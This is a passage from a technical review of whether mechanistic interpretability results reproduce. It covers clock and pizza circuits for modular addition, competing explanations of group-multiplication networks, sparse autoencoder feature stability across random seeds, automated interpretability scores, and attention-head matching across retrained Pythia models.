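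These networks receive two elements of a group and have to name the result of combining them. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element changes nothing, every element has one that undoes it, and when combining three in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. For example, the hours on a 12-hour clock form a group under addition. On the clock, 9 + 5 = 2, adding 12 (or 0) changes nothing, and adding 7 undoes adding 5. The ways of shuffling a row of cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Many networks learn to do these tasks perfectly, but researchers disagree about how they do it.

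### Clocks and pizzas

For clock arithmetic, researchers often use a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113. In early 2023, a team led by Neel Nanda reported that a small transformer placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. If A and B are the angles of the inputs and C is the angle of a possible answer, then

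clock score = cos(A + B − C).

The right answer scores 1, but its neighbour, 3, scores 0.87. Trained networks get a clearer result by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another method. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A transformer's attention can multiply, but in a version with constant attention the network has to manage without it. The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, and doubling this gives 420° again. For 1 + 1 the midpoint lies at 30°, which doubles to 60°, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. The method fails for opposite hours such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre. Its score is

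pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

The right answer therefore scores 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7, while the clock method gives it 1 in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues tested this difference. When they isolated single circles in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%. In a standard transformer, the score of the right answer depended much less on the distance between the inputs. As the team increased the share of ordinary attention, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. However, these comparisons included only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones.

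For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the flat disc that averaging predicts, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that, with either kind of attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when the two inputs were equal or close together. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

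This is good evidence against two entirely separate algorithms. But Zhong and colleagues had also compared the final scores and found that the two networks differed there. Networks can process their inputs the same way at first but differ later, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much of the computation the comparison covers.

An overlapping team had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks to a way of adding with remainders. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, for example, divide each number by 3, which leaves remainders of 0 and 2, and then by 4, which leaves 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and the only hour that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2. A prime such as 59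 can't be split into smaller factors the way 12 can be split into 3 and 4, so the networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles.

McCracken and colleagues tested this description on networks with one to four layers, varying the seeds, training settings and modulus. Replacing the neurons with idealised waves usually left accuracy intact. The description has therefore reproduced more widely than the clock or pizza algorithms, but it also rules out less, because the team counts both algorithms as ways of carrying it out.

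### Representations or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to other groups using *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For the clock, the matrix for 9 rotates a point by 270° and the matrix for 5 rotates it by 150°, so their product is the matrix for 2. The six possible shuffles of three cards correspond to the six ways of rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle onto itself, each of which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix.

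The main experiment used shuffles of five cards. There are 120 of these, which makes 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network scores each possible answer c by

score = trace(Mₐ × M_b × M_c⁻¹),

where the M's are the matrices for the two inputs and the answer, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and that happens when c is the right answer. On the clock, the formula gives 2 cos(A + B − C), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

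The evidence looked convincing. Two representations explained nearly all of the variation in the network's input embeddings and 85% of the variation in its output scores. The team recovered the product matrices almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Ablating the product of the larger representation raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

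Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks with different model seeds. The most common representations were the "sign" representation, a single number recording whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Another four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The number of representations each network learned also varied. The researchers took this as support for weak universality, the claim that networks learn circuits from the same family, but not for strong universality, the claim that they learn the same circuits each time. They could not explain why one four-dimensional representation was more common than the other.

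Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same task and architecture and reached a different conclusion. Of the six ways to shuffle three cards, two leave the third card in place. These two form a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside the full one. Its *cosets* sort all six shuffles by where they send the third card, with two shuffles for each place. On the clock, the hours with the same remainder after division by 3, such as {2, 5, 8, 11}, form a coset.

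Suppose a neuron in the five-card network tests whether two shuffles together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle sends the card to some intermediate place, and the second brings the card from some intermediate place to place 1. The neuron adds one number for each:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle sends the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
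| Second shuffle takes the card from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is 0 only if the two places match. Five starting places and five end places give 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any shuffle. These neurons also output 0 for negative totals, so a single neuron gives the same output for a match and for some mismatches. A second neuron with the signs reversed solves this, because the two outputs add up to the absolute value of the total.

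Unlike the representation account, this account predicted that the networks would work better if every neuron output the absolute value of its total. When Stander and colleagues made this change without retraining, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

The team also trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cards and 100 on shuffles of six. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and the variation within cosets was usually less than a millionth of the total. The group of five-card shuffles has 156 subgroups, so searching through all of them could produce a weak match by chance, but is very unlikely to produce one this close. Removing the neurons that didn't match left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

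Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits an algorithm that uses cosets. For example, if a network counts how many cosets the right answer and a candidate share, its scores will correlate with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' formula even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it means multiplying 1s and −1s. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later opened their case for continuous review with this dispute.

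In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the networks learn sets of vectors that a representation only rearranges, as rotations and reflections rearrange the corners of a triangle. They call such a set a *ρ-set*. Both earlier teams could therefore be partly right. The matrices that move the triangle form a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. A neuron that follows a single corner depends only on where that corner goes, so its value is the same for every shuffle in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both properties.

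The new account also explained why the two four-dimensional representations weren't equally common. A complete circuit needs neurons for every pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively. Ranking all the representations by this minimum gives the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

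### An explanation that a program can check

Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Their program takes the network's weights and a description of what each neuron does, then builds an idealised network that follows the description exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and the most that lead could shrink in the real network. If the lead is 10 and can shrink by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer. If it could shrink by as much as 12, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right for that pair.

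The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass. A false description can lower this figure but cannot raise it above the network's true accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation should give a high guarantee in less time. Under the ρ-set account, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so the program saves time by running that network only once to check its accuracy.

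The table shows the averages for 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The average of 50.4% is misleading, because most networks had a guaranteed accuracy close to either 100% or 0%. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Many of the others differed from the explanation in ways the team could identify, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. Researchers who examined only one or two carefully chosen networks could easily have missed this variation.

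The coset account's 0% shows that cosets alone, at least as Wu and colleagues formalised them, don't explain why the networks are so accurate. The account could still be true, because it leaves several things open, including many of the output weights, and the program has to allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The earlier interventions could not reveal that the explanation was incomplete. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using the coset method, the results went in the same direction as before.

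### When many explanations fit

The representation and coset accounts turned out to describe different aspects of one mechanism. Identifiability is a more serious problem when competing explanations conflict. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often such conflicts occur in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The two always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

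The team ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these subnetworks, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

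As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

These totals probably overstate how much the explanations seriously disagree. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts twice if it can be matched to the network in two ways. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases on which to test an explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.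 The variation among circuits in GPT-2 small could have a similar cause, though nobody can search that model exhaustively to check.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, and an explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. This is reasonable when the goal is prediction, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which neurons carry out a particular step, because the competing explanations differ on this.

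Stricter criteria could rule out some of the candidates, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the assumptions that connect a test result to a causal claim. For example, activation patching supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch doesn't also switch on another pathway that is normally inactive. A high faithfulness score can't show that this condition holds.

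Wu and colleagues' program is one way to apply a stricter standard, because errors or gaps in the explanation can lower the accuracy that the program can guarantee. Many of the XOR circuits might fail a test like this, since a subnetwork that works on its own may reveal little about the rest of the network. But while the program proves that a network is accurate, it doesn't prove that the explanation is the only correct one. Two conflicting explanations could both give high guarantees, and researchers would then have to choose between them based on speed or further predictions, such as which representations appear most often in newly trained networks.

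## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

Researchers have run the method-seed retest most thoroughly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which take much less compute to retrain than large language models. Retraining an SAE from different starting weights recovers many of the same features, but not all of them. The proportion recovered depends heavily on the type of SAE and on the rule for deciding that two features are the same.

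### From activations to features

An SAE takes an activation vector h from the language model, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces one number for each feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the corresponding feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has numbers, because researchers expect each activation vector to hold many concepts in superposition.

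Training adjusts the weights and the constants b_enc and b_dec to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its strength, α. Suppose h = (4, 3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can reconstruct h exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.8, 0.6). The penalty is 7α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the version with one active feature.

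In this original design, σ is a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers. With either design, many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the random starting weights influence which one training produces.

### Two runs on the same data

SAE features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run might correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers pair them up by the cosine similarity of their directions:

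cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions rarely score above 0.15, so they are unlikely to match by chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. The SAEs had 32,768 features each and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The researchers then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities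 were at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When the team trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. This share fell slowly as the team added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might never have a match, however many runs are added.

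Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic check. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words. Someone who had trained only that other SAE would probably have missed the country-name feature.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) matched features between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, and its examples also give an idea of what the threshold excludes. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparatives such as "more" followed by "than".

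SAEs that start from the same seed can look more alike than SAEs that start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from one seed. An earlier study had matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

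Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, again changing only the starting weights. They chose one SAE as the anchor. For each of its features, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction matched at 0.7 or above:

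reappearance probability ≈ (runs with a match) / 95

A feature with a score of at least 0.95 counts as stable, and one with a score of at most 0.05 counts as unstable. To count as stable, a feature must appear in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, which gives a score of 0.958, because 90 runs gives only 0.947. The standard error near this cut-off is about 0.02, so a new set of seeds could easily change how a feature with either score is classified. This uncertainty affects the size of the stable group more than the size of the unstable group. Among features with good automatic descriptions, 1,053 scored between 0.90 and 0.95, but only 220 scored between 0.05 and 0.10.

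The average score was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. In one comparison in the paper, 52% of features were in the stable group and 10% were in the unstable group. In another, for the same layer and dictionary size, the shares were 45% and 8%, so these figures are only approximate.

An average of 0.75 means that a second run matches about three quarters of the anchor's features. The comparable figure from Paulo and Belrose is 42%, probably lower in part because they required the encoder weights to match as well as the decoder directions. Their one-to-one pairing hardly matters, because both teams got nearly the same matches whether they paired features one-to-one or took the most similar feature.

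The teams also studied different networks and different places within them, and Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were at least twice as large. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose with dictionary size, from 6% with 16,384 features to 10% with 32,768 and 47% with 65,536. But at layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9% over the same range, so a larger dictionary isn't always less stable. Training length can't explain the gap between the teams' results, because Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens and found that longer training raises the overlap.

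Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than 50% of features remain the same across seeds. That fits the first paper's results but not the second's, and a single figure for SAEs in general would be misleading. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the type of SAE alone makes a large difference at layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance in this table is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

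| SAE type | Features active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The older ReLU design is by far the most stable across seeds in this comparison, but it has the worst reconstruction.

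The most stable SAE is not necessarily the best at finding true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU and two other designs recovered only 7% to 9%, although all four had an explained variance of 0.71. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK on GPT-2 at a similar sparsity, but it found fewer of the known directions in the artificial data. The two kinds of data are too different to support a firm conclusion, but a design could plausibly learn the same wrong features with every seed.

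### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by comparing the effects of removing unstable and stable ones. Unstable features fire on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on about 0.44%, so they zeroed N random stable features in one test and 4N random unstable features in the other, which roughly equalised the amount of activity removed. They measured how far the explained variance fell, then inserted the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

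Removing unstable features did little harm by either measure, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more harm. This is good evidence that stable features matter much more than unstable ones on ordinary text. But an average over ordinary text could hide a feature that matters a lot on a few rare inputs, and unstable features are generally rarer.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable features typically mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Stable features more often respond to something like expressions of purpose, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable features. In a test with 100 features, GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its description alone 88% of the time.

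### One plane with different axes

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. As an example of the second case, one SAE might learn three directions in a plane within the activation space, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another learns three in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reach any point in the plane by combining at most two of its directions.

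| Point in the plane | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° spoke | 60° spoke + 300° spoke |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0° spoke + 120° spoke | 60° spoke |

Each spoke is 60 degrees from the nearest spoke in the other SAE, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share no features, yet they describe the same plane. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set of spokes is better, and the starting weights determine which one the SAE learns.

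Language models seem to represent some concepts in more than one dimension. In Mistral-7B, activations for the names of the months form a ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an ordinary SAE describes this ring mostly with 12 separate features. They also prove that if an SAE can activate fewer directions at once than a concept has dimensions, the number of directions it needs grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. An SAE that uses one direction at a time for a ring has to place many around it, and small shifts in their positions would barely change the reconstruction.

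Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared structure among the unstable features in GPT-2. They calculated an effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. For unstable features it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable sets of the same size. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also accounted for the unstable features in another run almost as well as for those in the first. A classifier trained to identify unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another.

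So the individual features change from run to run, but the region they occupy is much more reproducible. The real case is more complicated than a two-dimensional plane, since 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450. To test whether the mechanism could produce instability, the team generated artificial activations from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared with an average probability of about 0.25, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

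### Good explanations for an untrained network

Researchers usually label SAE features much as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues labelled neurons. One language model, the explainer, writes a description of the feature, and a second, the judge, uses that description to predict where the feature fires. The feature's interpretability score measures how well the judge predicts this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a control like the one behind the dead-salmon argument. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE using *fuzzing*, a test in which they marked words in a passage and asked the judge whether the feature fires on them.

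For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Features from the random networks were easy to explain because random weights preserve information about the input words, as in the BERT experiment with film reviews. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a single word, and the explainer can describe it correctly. One such feature fired on "trainers", another on "small" and another on "tasks".

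Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but in random networks it generally stayed low. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was also wider for the smallest models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores distinguish trained from random networks well, and SAEs had extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

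Comparing features across seeds distinguishes trained from randomly initialised models more clearly than average explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, and most were unstable, although automatic explanations could still score highly. The drop held across a wide range of matching thresholds.

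Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights. A third trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at or above 0.8. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. The headline scores were 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

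The third baseline isn't very random, since a direction can change a good deal during training before its similarity falls to 0.8. But it still shows that an SAE can score well on benchmarks without learning its directions freely. Comparing seeds would immediately identify a baseline with a completely frozen decoder, because two such SAEs with different seeds would have unrelated random directions and share almost no features.

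### Coffee and coffins

Perhaps the best-known SAE result is Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found features for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers could also steer the model by turning a feature up or down. Outsiders can't rerun this study because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) therefore tried to get the same kinds of results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. This is a transfer test under the categories in the earlier table of retests.

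The basic results replicated. Feature 9463 in layer 18, automatically labeled as mentions of coffee, fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity increased across four groups of sentences, from those unrelated to coffee to those directly about it. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Turning the feature up with a steering coefficient of 2 changed the completion to coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

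Other features matched their labels less well. Feature 30028 in layer 29 also has a label about coffee, but it fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the team turned it down strongly and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Steering worked, but it confirmed that the feature was about spelling and that the label was wrong.

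Ronge and colleagues also found similar problems in layer 18 of this 32-layer model. This matters because Anthropic had studied a middle layer, and features tied to spelling wouldn't be very surprising in layer 29, which is close to the output. In layer 18, a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" also fired on other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on a photographer's exposure settings.

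The effect of steering also depended on the layer and the strength. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers often had little effect. Useful coefficients ranged from 2 for a coffee feature to 15 for a feature that makes the model write "would have". Ronge and colleagues say they hand-picked these examples, so they can't show how common such failures are, but they are enough to show that researchers need to check a feature's label against similar words before relying on it.

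### The same feature with a different score

Automatic scores vary even when the feature stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model, and the wording of the description. For each change, they calculated

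ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance in the same feature's scores across conditions is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the paper counts as good. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one condition is almost useless for predicting its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

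| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. In detection, it picks out the passages where the feature fires. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activity is limited to the concept in the description.

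Drawing new examples from the same collection was enough to make most of these scores almost useless for comparing features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. When a paper displays its ten most interpretable features, their selection may therefore be largely due to luck.

A score can be sound and still have a low ICC. A feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub, and if most features are about equally interpretable, even a little noise will reorder them. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two general collections of web text, and specialised features can't easily explain that result.

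Average scores were steadier. The average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. Heap and colleagues' comparison uses averages and gave similar results with detection and fuzzing, so noise in individual scores doesn't overturn it. Comparisons between SAE designs are less reliable. Design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, and the other choices together always accounted for more. If two papers report slightly different averages for two designs, the difference could easily come from the text or the explainer.

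Averages also weight every feature equally, although some are far more active than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, a difference that an unweighted average hides.

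### Attempts to make features more reproducible

Longer training helps up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main design from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule to compare SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference with less data, so stopping training when reconstruction stopped improving would have been too early for reproducible features.

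However, this may not be a test of different seeds. In two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights. The SAEs probably shared a seed, which could make the percentages higher than independent runs would give.

Changing the training objective can also increase stability, but it usually makes reconstruction worse. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, since ordinary training tends to neglect them. This reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse. Dalili and Mahdavi changed the SAE itself, so that each unit learns a small subspace instead of a single direction. On Mistral-7B, one unit captured the whole ring of months. On GPT-2, reconstruction was again worse. If much of the instability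 comes from arbitrary axes, subspaces should recur more reliably than individual directions, but the main experiments tested whether the method keeps a concept within one unit, not whether it gives the same result with another seed.

Pooling features across runs largely avoided this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They used the 16,384 most reproducible features to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE contained far fewer unstable features, and its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, though it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

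Pooling requires several training runs, although a modest number was enough. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests the less stable directions help with reconstruction. Because pooling selects whatever this kind of SAE finds most often, it will keep any bias all the runs share.

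## Attention heads in independently trained language models

The random starting point matters for the language model as well as for the SAE. If a lab retrained GPT-2 small from new random weights, the same kinds of attention heads might not appear, or might appear in different places. The small arithmetic networks drew on one family of circuits, but the mix varied between runs. Many researchers rely on collections of training runs released by others to study the same question in language models.

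Several of the studies below use the models released with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They come from 45 new training runs of Pythia, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the way the training text was shuffled and cut into sequences, so either could cause a difference between runs.

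Runs of the same model size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the 410M runs had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Researchers should look for such runs before comparing heads, because a head may be missing only because training went badly.

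### What counts as the same head

Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, but the order of the layers isn't. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping the weights of two heads doesn't change the layer's output. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track noun phrases. In a retrained copy, the claim that some heads in layer 4 do this is more likely to hold than the claim about heads 1 and 2.

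The experiments mostly test three of Trott's five kinds of correspondence: *position* (the layer or relative depth), *function* (which researchers can test by removing or patching heads) and *development* (when in training a head appears). Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the other kinds as additional evidence.

### Matching heads by where they attend

The largest comparison is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 1,210 networks: 24 small designs with 2, 4 or 8 layers, each trained 50 times, and two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained five times.

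For each head, they recorded how much attention every token paid to every earlier token on 100 prompts. They compared this pattern with the pattern of each head in the same layer of another network, using cosine similarity averaged over the prompts, and kept the best match:

stability of a head = average, over the other networks, of its highest similarity to any head in the same layer

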